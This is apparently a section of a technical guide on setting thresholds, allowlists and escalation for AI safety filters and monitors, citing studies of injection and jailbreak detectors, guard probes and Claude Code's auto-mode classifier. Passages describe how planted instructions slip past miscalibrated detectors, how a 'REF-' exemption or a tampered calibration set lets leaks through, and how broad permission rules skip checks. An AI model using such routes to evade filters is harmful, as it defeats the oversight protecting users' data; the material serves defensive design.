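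The ratios that the bank wrote down with its coverage floors give thresholds directly. A payment triggered by planted text, at 10,000 wrong blocks, gets 0.0001, and a customer's own card number, at 5, gets 0.17. A gentler action lowers the threshold further. If masking a card number annoys customers a tenth as much as blocking the whole reply, the ratio rises from 5 to 50 and the filter should start masking at 0.02. (Sending a middle band of scores to a reviewer follows the same logic, with the reviewer's time as the cost.)

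The cost rule does not account for the coverage floor. If its threshold would push coverage below the floor, the team has to lower the threshold and accept the extra false alarms.

### Why a score is seldom a probability

The rule works only if the detector is calibrated: of all the items it scores at 0.2, 20% must really be harmful, and likewise at every other score. To check this, a team can sort labelled items into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its items that are harmful. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

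ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*h*ᵦ − *s*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of items in bin β, *N* is the total, *h*ᵦ is the harmful share and *s*ᵦ is the average score.

Raw scores usually fail this test on live traffic, partly because harmful items are far more common in training data. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a training set that is half harmful, and it scores a reply at 0.9. The odds of harm are 9 to 1 in the training set. In the running example, only one output in a thousand is harmful, so the odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the true probability is about 0.9%. For the same reason, the bank's thresholds of 0.005 and 0.2 correspond to raw scores of about 0.83 and 0.996. A developer who set the raw threshold to 0.005 would block replies with as little as a five-in-a-million chance of a leak. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each look as they did in training,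 which is rarely exactly true.

A team that replaces its detector can't keep the old threshold, because detectors use the scale from 0 to 1 very differently. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. This involves the same kind of threshold, though it isn't a safety task. To keep false alarms at 2%, one model needed a threshold of 0.205 and another needed 0.725. One model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another's threshold. The model that ranked the moments best was also the worst calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the best-calibrated model.

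A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 7% of documents contain an attack, a detector that gives every document a score of 0.07 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell attacks from harmless documents. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found a partial version of this problem in the larger Prompt Guard 2. Its calibration error was only 0.062 on a set of documents where 7% contained a planted scam or piece of misinformation. But the attacks' average score was 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least four in five of them. The detector still ranked attacks above harmless documents fairly well, and at a threshold of 0.004 it missed only 22% of the attacks.

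Teams can often improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the detector's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. Na (2026) cut one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5% this way in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* The adjustment keeps every item in the same order, so it makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't improve the detector. Temperature scaling also needs labelled data near the threshold. At a true probability of around 0.005, a sample of 2,000 replies contains only about ten that leak anything, too few to tell 0.005 from 0.007.

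If the team can't calibrate the scores, it can apply the same costs to counts. It picks a few candidate thresholds, estimates the wrong blocks and misses at each, and adds up the damage. With invented figures for a million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are leaks:

| Threshold | Wrong blocks | Misses | Total cost if a miss equals 200 wrong blocks | Total cost if a miss equals 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
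| High | 1,000 | 200 | 41,000 | 1,800 |
| Middle | 9,990 | 50 | 19,990 | 10,190 |
| Low | 40,000 | 20 | 44,000 | 40,080 |

The public chatbot should use the middle threshold, and the investigators' assistant should use the high one. The score can be on any scale. The estimate of misses is the weak part because it depends on how well the harmful test items represent real leaks.

### A false-positive budget

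Many teams can't agree on what a leak costs, or have too few harmful examples to estimate misses. They can set a false-positive budget instead, which is the largest share of harmless items they are willing to flag. To find the threshold, the team scores a sample of harmless items from the product where the filter will run, sorts the scores and picks the point that the right share exceeds. In symbols, for a budget α and a harmless sample *C*,

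threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in *C*

With 2,000 harmless replies and a 1% budget, the threshold goes just below the 20th-highest score. The filter then flags 20 of the 2,000.

The true rate on future traffic will differ from 1%, because the sample is limited. The standard error is about √(α(1 − α)/*n*):

| Harmless examples | Standard error | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
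| 200 | 0.7 points | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 points | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.07 points | 0.9% to 1.1% |

With 200 examples, the error is nearly as large as the target.

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, turns the quantile into a guarantee. For a new item with score *s*, the team counts how many of the *n* harmless examples score at least as high and calculates

*p*-value = (1 + that count) / (*n* + 1)

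The filter flags the item if the *p*-value is at most α. The *p*-value measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless item, not the probability that the item is harmful. With 2,000 examples and a 1% budget, the filter flags anything above the 20th-highest score, which is one place stricter than the simple quantile. With fewer than 99 examples, the *p*-value cannot be as low as 1%, so the filter flags nothing. A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples.

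The guarantee is that a harmless item has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, averaged over all the samples the team might have drawn. A particular sample can still give a higher rate. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new harmless item could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sample. A sample from March may not meet this assumption in April, when customers ask about tax forms. A sample of items confirmed as harmless may not meet it either, because people tend to confirm the easy ones.

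Harmful items in the sample can also push the threshold too high. In the running example, 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and most of those score near the top. If the team skipped labelling and flagged the top 1% of all traffic, the false-positive rate would be about 0.9%, which is close enough to the 1% budget. If the budget were 0.1%, the harmful items would largely determine the threshold, and the filter would let many of them through. People should read the highest-scoring items and remove the harmful ones before the team sets a threshold.

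A limit on false positives doesn't show how many harmful requests a filter catches, so the team still has to measure that for each kind of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from Reflection AI that scores conversations for 14 kinds of harm. With one threshold that flagged 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. The filter allows a separate threshold for each category, so a team could lower the one for chemical weapons and raise another to stay within the limit. If no combination of thresholds meets both the limit and the minimum coverage for each category, the team needs a better detector or a higher limit.

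### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested the conformal method in October 2026 on about 40,000 public emails. The task was to flag phishing and spam, which a team tunes in the same way as an output filter. They took three classifiers, aimed for a 1% false-positive rate, and compared the conformal threshold, set on 2,000 legitimate emails, with an ordinary one chosen on a validation set:

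| Classifier | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small trained model | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For Claude, the conformal threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008 and recall by 6.3 points. It met the 1% target for all three classifiers. The threshold only picks a different point on each classifier's existing trade-off between false positives and recall, so it did not improve the classifiers themselves.

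The loss for GPT-4o was large because its scores were coarse. When asked for a probability, GPT-4o used only ten different numbers and Claude only eleven, while BERT produced 1,176. A threshold can only go between two of those numbers. For Claude, a budget of 5% gave exactly the same filter as a budget of 1%, and a budget of 10% gave one that flagged 6% of legitimate emails. Temperature scaling didn't change the decisions, because it shifts the scores without separating emails that share one. Ties probably explain much of the ordinary threshold's overshoot too. If the 99th percentile falls inside a large group of emails with the same score, a filter that acts at that score flags the whole group.

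Averaging several answers gives finer-grained scores. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, scores based on one answer per email took only 33 different values, and recall was 28.5% at the conformal threshold. Averaging three answers per email gave 105 different values and raised recall to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate still at 0.5%. However, this triples the cost of each check, and recall is still well below what BERT achieved at almost no cost.

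The false-positive rate in the experiment also depended heavily on the calibration sample. When the researchers calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another, the rate was 2.1%, twice the target. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate examples. In their tests with only 100, the rate averaged 0.6% but varied by about 0.6 percentage points between samples.

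### Thresholds set on other traffic

Developers often use a detector's default threshold or one chosen on a public dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) tested such thresholds with five jailbreak detectors on four small open models, for 20 pairs in all. Four of the detectors read the model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. For each pair, the study set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tried it on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

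The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 pairs on each of two collections of real prompts. For the detector MTK on Llama 2, it reached 23.6% on one of these collections, ToxicChat, and the worst pair reached 30.4%. With a sample of 200, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 pairs were above that on ToxicChat. Real prompts scored higher than Dolly's tidy ones. For MTK, a Dolly sample led to more false positives than a sample of real prompts of the same size, so the small sample wasn't the main cause.

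Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on real prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on Llama 2 fell to 5.4%, but its average detection across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher figure had never been achievable at a 5% false-positive rate on real traffic. Detection of some families fell almost to zero. MTK caught 11.4% of one family on Llama 2, although it caught all of them once the false-positive rate rose to 7.6%. A team that tested only at a 5% false-positive rate would not learn that allowing about two more percentage points would let it catch a whole family of attacks. The models are old and the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to current products, but the shift in false positives occurs even without an attacker.

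A threshold can fail even when the new traffic comes from the same kind of product. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between email agents. It flags a reply if too much of its text matches the records the agent retrieved. Xiao had two models write 192 harmless replies each and set a threshold for each model that would allow at most three alarms, and neither threshold produced any. On 192 new harmless replies per model, with different request templates and record formats, the detector flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. With no alarms in the first 192 replies, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as about 2%, so chance can't explain either result. Half of the replies were quotations or reused templates that the user had asked for, which is more than most inboxes contain.

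The stricter threshold also greatly reduced coverage. Of the 19 replies that passed planted instructions on to later agents, the detector caught 11 at the default threshold and 1 at the stricter one.

Biswas changed the attacks as well as the harmless text. He set thresholds for three injection detectors to flag 1% of harmless short prompts, then kept those thresholds for other material:

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
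|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless emails and tables flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Instructions hidden in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The hidden instructions in the last row told the model, for example, to translate its answer or write it in code. ProtectAI's threshold flagged 40% of harmless documents and missed 69% of these attacks.

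Biswas emphasises that the detectors missed attacks with high confidence, giving them scores close to 0. The thresholds were so low that this was almost guaranteed, since any attack missed at a threshold of 0.028 must have scored below 0.028. The miss rates are more useful than these scores.

He also used a small language model as a judge, and its threshold had the opposite problem. It was too high for documents, so the judge flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, a tenth of the 1% budget, and missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions. The judge still scored a random attack above a random harmless document about 91% of the time, so resetting the threshold on harmless documents would have caught more attacks within the same budget. As with Anthropic's weapons filter in production, a borrowed threshold that flags less than planned can reduce coverage unnecessarily.

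### Guards that reason first

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This tends to make them more accurate at their default setting, but it can leave the team with no threshold to adjust.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested a small model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning. The score was the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe" in its verdict. With reasoning, the default setting caught 76.9% of unsafe items on average across nine tests, but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a threshold high enough to flag at most 1% of safe items, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

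When a model reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning pushes its scores to the extremes. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the verdict almost always matches it, even if the reasoning is wrong. False positives then score as high as true positives, so a threshold can't separate them.

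Na found a more extreme case in a reasoning guard for text and images, where 99.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard's recall fell by about 90%.

Current models can also score well at default settings but miss many harmful requests when false positives are capped. Ovalle and colleagues gave several models Reflection AI's policy and compared them with the company's own filter, which produces scores without writing any text. At default settings, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly equalled the filter on harmful requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and the filter caught 78.6%. On responses, GLM-5.3-Flash caught 48.3% and the filter caught 93.2%. Reflection AI wrote the policy, built the benchmark and trained its filter on that policy, which surely favours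 the filter. But the gap between DeepSeek's F1 and its detection rate at the 5% limit doesn't depend on whose policy was used.

In the Apple tests, Chegini and colleagues found that asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well than using the probability of the verdict word. On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Combining the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it worked better and kept most of the strengths of both. Averaging several runs, as with GPT-4o on the emails, helps only if the runs disagree. When Na made his reasoning guard redo its reasoning from scratch, its verdict changed on only 2.5% of text items, so averaging would probably add little there.

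A reasoning guard can still be the right choice if its one operating point suits the product. The team can also shift that point by rewriting the policy in the guard's prompt, but it has to measure each new version to see how far the point moved. Before buying any guard, a team should plot its scores on a few hundred of the team's own harmless items. If nearly all the scores are at 0 or 1, changing the threshold will have almost no effect.

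### Small samples and chosen contexts

Because a threshold set for one context can work badly in another, a team may want a separate one for every product, language and customer group. Each threshold then has to be set from a smaller sample. Suppose the bank creates thirty contexts and uses 200 harmless examples in each to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the contexts are identical, two or three will probably have a true false-positive rate above 2%. About five will have a rate below 0.35%, and the filter will miss more harm there than it needs to. Most of the differences between the thirty thresholds will be noise.

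The team can avoid much of this by starting every context at the shared threshold and changing a context's threshold only when local data clearly support it. It can also merge contexts in which harmless outputs get similar scores.

Different thresholds also let attackers choose the weakest filter. The bank's public chatbot and its mortgage calculator might use the same model with the same access to data. If the filter catches 95% of leaks in the chatbot and 60% in the calculator, anyone who wants the data will use the calculator, and the bank's coverage against them is 60%, whatever the average is. The coverage floor therefore has to hold in every context that an attacker can reach. A looser threshold is safer where the product can do less, for example if the mortgage calculator can't read account records.

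The filter also needs information about its context, which should not come from the user, because anyone can type "I am a fraud investigator". Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the retrieved record and the reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A check given only the text must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one case in each pair wrong. A check that was also given the policy got all 128 cases right.

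The bank should therefore determine the context from something it controls, such as the staff login or the server that runs the product. On Microsoft's platform, where each request can specify a filter configuration by name, the bank's own server should set that name, because a customer could otherwise request the investigators' settings through the browser. An attacker may still steal an investigator's login, so the bank should limit how much damage one account can do, even in the loosest context.

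### Model updates

A model update can make a threshold wrong. Probes are especially vulnerable because they use the guarded model's activations, which an update changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped in a newer version of the model. They ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates.

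The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and how the model received the prompt, so the results don't show which updates are dangerous. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, moved by less than 0.006 in every test where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but many harmless items may now be above the threshold. A team that checks only AUROC after an update will miss such changes in the false-positive rate.

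The team can correct the false-positive rate by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them again with the new model and resetting the threshold at the same quantile. In the first nine tests, this brought the rate back to within 4% of its target on average, without any new labels. Bista and colleagues recommend the same order for any classifier: finish the update, freeze it, score fresh harmless examples, set the threshold, and only then deploy. If the filter reads only text, updating the guarded model doesn't change how the filter scores text, but the new model may write differently enough that the team needs a new sample anyway.

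Resetting a threshold from stored prompts makes those prompts a target for tampering. Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts in a set of 1,000 with harmful ones that the probe scored very high. A 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores in the set, so the replacements raised it so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Its false-positive rate would still have looked excellent. The team should control who can edit the stored set, have people read its highest-scoring prompts, and run known harmful items through the filter after every reset.

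### When one threshold is better

A single global threshold is easier to test, explain and repair, and attackers can't look for a context where it is looser. It also prevents a common way of overestimating a detector's performance. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, point out that vendors often tune a detector separately on each benchmark and then report the results together, though no customer will run it that way. They tested their own detector on 16 public datasets with one threshold, chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%.

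The paper also proposes a test of whether one threshold is enough. For each source of traffic, the team finds the threshold that would give the target false-positive rate on that source. If these local thresholds are all close to the global one, separate settings would gain little. If they are far apart, the global threshold misses the target rate on at least one source.

Goehausen and Sousa chose thresholds on five different parts of their data and got values from 0.20 to 0.65. They describe this as tight clustering because F1 was about 98.6% each time. But their baseline figures imply that about 73% of the samples were attacks, and with so many attacks, F1 is a poor measure of false positives. A team should compare the global threshold's false-positive rates across contexts, because users will notice those.

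The bank's payment check should use one strict threshold for every product. A miss is so serious that no product would justify a looser one, and harmful examples are too rare to tune thirty separate thresholds. The account-number check can have a second threshold for the investigators, because the bank knows who they are, has thousands of harmless replies to them for calibration, and has decided that a leak there matters much less. A new product with only a hundred conversations should use the global threshold until it has at least a thousand harmless examples of its own.

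## Allowlists and exemptions

A filter with a looser threshold for the bank's investigators still checks their replies. An exemption goes further and lets some items through regardless of what they would have scored. Teams usually keep exemptions in an allowlist, a list of the values, patterns, tools or users that a check lets through.

An exemption works at once and needs no retraining. It is also an easy way to lose coverage without noticing, because an exempted item raises no alarm whether or not it is harmful. How much a team can lose depends on what is on the list:

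| On the list | Example | What the filter stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | The bank's published helpline number | One string, wherever it appears |
| Patterns | Any phone number with the same prefix | Every string of that form, including ones nobody has reviewed |
| Tools or actions | An agent's file search | Everything the agent does with that tool |
| Verified users | A professional penetration tester | Whole kinds of request from those users |

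### One phone number or ten thousand

In the bank's sample of 400 flagged outputs, 95 were false alarms caused by missing context. Suppose all 95 contained the bank's helpline number, 202-555-0123. Scaled to daily volume, that would be about 2,600 false alarms a day. If the team exempts this exact number, daily false alarms fall from 9,990 to about 7,390 and precision rises from 8.7% to 11.4%. Coverage stays the same because the number is already public on the bank's website. The exemption has to apply only to the number, because the same reply might also contain a customer's number.

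Now suppose a developer exempts every number that starts with 202-555, perhaps because several of the bank's branches have numbers with that prefix. The exemption covers 10,000 numbers, some of which belong to customers. If 60 of the 950 leaks the filter catches each day are customers' numbers with this prefix, the filter will miss them, and coverage will fall from 95% to 89%. The broad exemption will still look slightly better than the narrow one to anyone who only counts alarms.

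Presidio, an open-source PII tool, supports both exact and pattern-based exemptions. Developers can pass it an allow list along with the text, and it drops any finding the list covers. By default, a finding must match an entry exactly, so "(202) 555-0123" and "+1 202 555 0123" need separate entries. In the other setting, Presidio treats the entries as regular expressions (search patterns) and accepts a match anywhere in the finding. The entry "555-0123" would then also exempt 415-555-0123, which could be someone else's number. Developers can avoid this by marking the start and end of the pattern or by listing the few common ways of writing the number.

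Even an exact value is safe to allowlist only if it has one meaning. Presidio applies its allowlist to every type of personal data it finds, so a shoe shop that adds "Jordan" to stop false positives on the brand will also exempt every customer called Jordan.

### How exemptions widen in Claude Code

Outside auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, and users can write rules that approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one such rule for the shell, the program through which the agent runs commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule such as "Bash(python:*)", which allows any command that starts with "python". Such a rule is nearly as permissive as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or run any other command.

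Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Of the people who wrote a rule, 97% had in effect exempted everything if the figures cover all users, and 48% had if they cover only those with a rule. Either way, the share was large and growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

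A user who has approved "python test.py" and "python build.py" several times each will want one rule that covers both, and the shortest such rule allows every Python program.

In Anthropic's auto mode, permission rules take effect before the classifier runs, so broad rules would let the commands most able to do damage skip the classifier, making the mode nearly pointless. Auto mode therefore sets aside rules known to allow arbitrary code: blanket shell access, wildcards for interpreters such as Python and Node, and package managers' "run" commands. It doesn't change the user's settings file, and the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force throughout.

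Anthropic admits that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. For example, a seemingly narrow rule that allows a project's test runner can be dangerous because tests are programs, and auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check. If the rule stayed in force, the agent could write a harmful test and run it without the classifier checking either step. So a team that wants to exempt a command has to consider everything the command can be made to do, not just its normal use.

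Auto mode also has a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. An agent could still read a file of passwords, but to send them anywhere it would have to take another action, such as a web request, which the classifier checks. The exemption for reading depends on that later check. If a team then exempts a tool that can send data, the agent could leak the passwords unchecked, even though each exemption looked reasonable on its own.

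A better filter can make some allowlists unnecessary. Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for its 550 employees, told Anthropic that its development process no longer depends on hand-maintained command allowlists.

### Exempting verified users

Knowing who is asking helps when a hired security tester and a thief could send the same request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use. Defenders still need the most capable models, so Anthropic lets them apply for weaker filters.

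The current terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
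| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program also leaves the biology filters unchanged.

Verification lowers the share of criminals among the people who get access. Consider a hypothetical program in which 10,000 people apply for help with writing exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. If the program approves 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the criminals, 7,922 people get access, two of them criminals. That share has fallen from 1% to about 0.025%, so blocking this group's exploit work would almost always block honest people. Two criminals with a very capable model could still do serious damage, which is a good reason to keep some prohibitions in every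 tier.

In the same example, the program turns away 1,980 honest people. Verification is also a filter, with its own misses and false positives. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of the terms, Anthropic warned that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

Many rules in the current version keep the exemption from spreading. In Anthropic's developer console, access applies only to workspaces an administrator selects, which can't include the default workspace. If a company exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Approval covers work on the company's own systems, and a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, which would extend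 the exemption to unverified people. Team plans are a weakness in this design because they can't split access between users, so colleagues who do no security work also get the Defense tier.

An account with weaker filters is also worth stealing. Defense applicants must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, that tier will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data to look for misuse. The default retention period for its Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

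Biologists had to wait longer for exemptions than security researchers. In August 2026, Fable 5 still handed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that this made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. The company developed its biology access program with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

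OpenAI asks biology applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. Their research purpose also has to fit the institution's mission, so a pharmacology department could justify a request to study toxins more easily than a marketing agency could. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

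### Delay, identity checks and exclusion

A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and passing verification the same afternoon, during the program's first weeks. But demand has since pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, which helps a malware analyst more than a penetration tester whose contract is about to start.

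Individuals have to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies and digital driving licences, and an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and the selfie. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares the process with banks' checks on their customers, in which riskier activity leads to deeper review and continued monitoring. The comparison is fair. The paper's author couldn't tell whether Anthropic wanted to prevent harm or to protect itself from lawsuits, but a company could easily have both motives, and outsiders can't separate them.

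The complaint that these rules exclude legitimate users is harder to answer. Individuals can get only the Defense tier, so a freelance penetration tester can't get approval for exploit development, even with the same certificates as a tester at a large firm. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules probably keep out some criminals, who could otherwise qualify by registering a company in an afternoon, but they also favour established firms over newcomers. The filter's statistics may not show this harm, because if the written policy is to block exploit development by unverified users, a block on an honest freelancer counts as correct.

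Approval doesn't end the false alarms, either. Anthropic warns members that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows.

### Meta's cross-check

Applicants for cyber verification are at least asked what they do for a living. Meta's older cross-check program exempted people for their importance, protecting prominent accounts on Facebook and Instagram from mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined the program in a policy advisory opinion in December 2022.

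Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. To reduce false positives, its cross-check program gave posts from listed accounts extra human review before removal. This review took more than five days on average, and posts that Meta had already judged to break its rules stayed up until it ended. By then, most of the people who would ever see a post had probably seen it.

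The Oversight Board concluded that Meta's cross-check program served the company's business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta cited for it. Meta had also failed to track whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate, so it couldn't show that the exemption achieved its purpose. The lists had grown to cover at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to the Wall Street Journal, whose 2021 reporting prompted the Board's review. An internal document described the lists as scattered around the company with no clear owner.

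The Board recommended hiding serious violations during the extra review, which would have kept most of the protection against mistakes while losing much less coverage. It also wanted Meta to withdraw protection from commercially important accounts that kept breaking the rules. In March 2023 Meta accepted 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to label the protected accounts publicly.

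### Keeping an exemption small

The bank could avoid Meta's mistakes by writing down each exemption with an owner, an end date and a check on what passes through it. With invented details, its list might look like this:

| Exemption | Owner | Ends | Check on what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-555-0123 in four written forms, for the phone-number check only | Contact-centre manager | After a year, or when the number changes | Software confirms that every exempted string is this number |
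| Searches of public help pages by the support agent | Head of engineering | At the next change to the search tool | Monthly replay of searches through the full filter |
| Full account numbers in replies to six named investigators | Head of fraud | After three months, or when someone leaves the team | People read 400 replies a quarter |

Each entry uses the narrowest match that solves the problem. The helpline number is exempt from only one check, and the investigators' exemption covers six named people instead of a department. Often a team can avoid an exemption by fixing a rule or loosening a threshold.

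The allowlist's owner should be someone who would have to answer for a leak. Claude Code's users write their own rules in the middle of a task, when they most want the prompts to stop, and the figures reflect this. At the bank, a developer could propose an exemption, but the person who controls the coverage floor would have to approve any that might let through harm above the agreed limit.

Exemptions need end dates even when they rest on facts that look permanent. If the bank gives up its helpline number, the phone company may assign it to a private customer, and the filter will go on ignoring it. The team should renew an exemption only if the log shows that it is still preventing false alarms. They can remove an entry that has matched nothing for three months.

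Presidio removes allowed findings from its results, so an application that stores only those results has no record of what the allowlist let through. The team can create one by running the detector again in shadow mode without the allowlist, on all the exempted traffic or a sample, and logging what it would have flagged.

People then have to label some of those would-be blocks, and any harm they find counts as missed, even though the filter was working as configured. A clean sample is only modest reassurance, because even if 400 of the investigators' replies contain no improper leak, the true share could still be about 1%. Testing exact values and patterns takes less work. The team can add 202-555-0124 to its daily test items, which would expose the developer's broad prefix rule within a day.

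Nothing the model reads should be able to trigger an exemption. Suppose the bank exempts any string that starts with "REF-", because its reference numbers look like account numbers. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email telling the model to write "REF-" before every account number, and the filter will let them all through. The helpline exemption doesn't have this weakness, because it releases only the helpline number. Exemptions for people need similar care, because a web page can contain the sentence "this user is a verified tester". Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool results and the agent's own messages from its classifier, so claims in them can't trigger an exemption. The bank should also keep its allowlist where neither the model nor its tools can edit it.

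## Escalating doubtful cases to a second check or a person

Escalation adds a check rather than removing one, as an exemption does. When the filter flags an item, a second model or a person decides whether to block it. The filter can then flag items freely, because the second check will correct most of its false positives before they affect a user.

The added check reviews only what the filter flagged, so it can't catch harmful items that the filter let through, and any harmful item it wrongly clears becomes another miss. Unless the team also lowers the filter's threshold, escalation can reduce false positives but can't raise coverage, and will usually lower it.

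### A fast check and a careful one

The usual automated arrangement puts a cheap, fast check in front of a slower, more careful one. Suppose the fast check has coverage *c* and false-positive rate *f*, and the careful check upholds a share *u* of the correct flags it receives and a share *v* of the false ones. Together they have

coverage = *cu*

false-positive rate = *fv*

If *c* and *u* are both 95%, coverage is about 90%, and the fast check would have to catch every harmful item to reach 95% coverage. The fast check therefore needs a lower threshold than it would need alone. The extra false flags take some computation, but users never see the ones the careful check clears.

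Claude Code's auto mode works this way, as Anthropic described in March 2026. Shell commands, web requests and other risky actions go to a fast check that answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, the same model reads the same material again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt hasn't changed, the second reading reuses most of the first one's computation. (Anthropic's weapons filter also has a cheap check in front of a more expensive one.)

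| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

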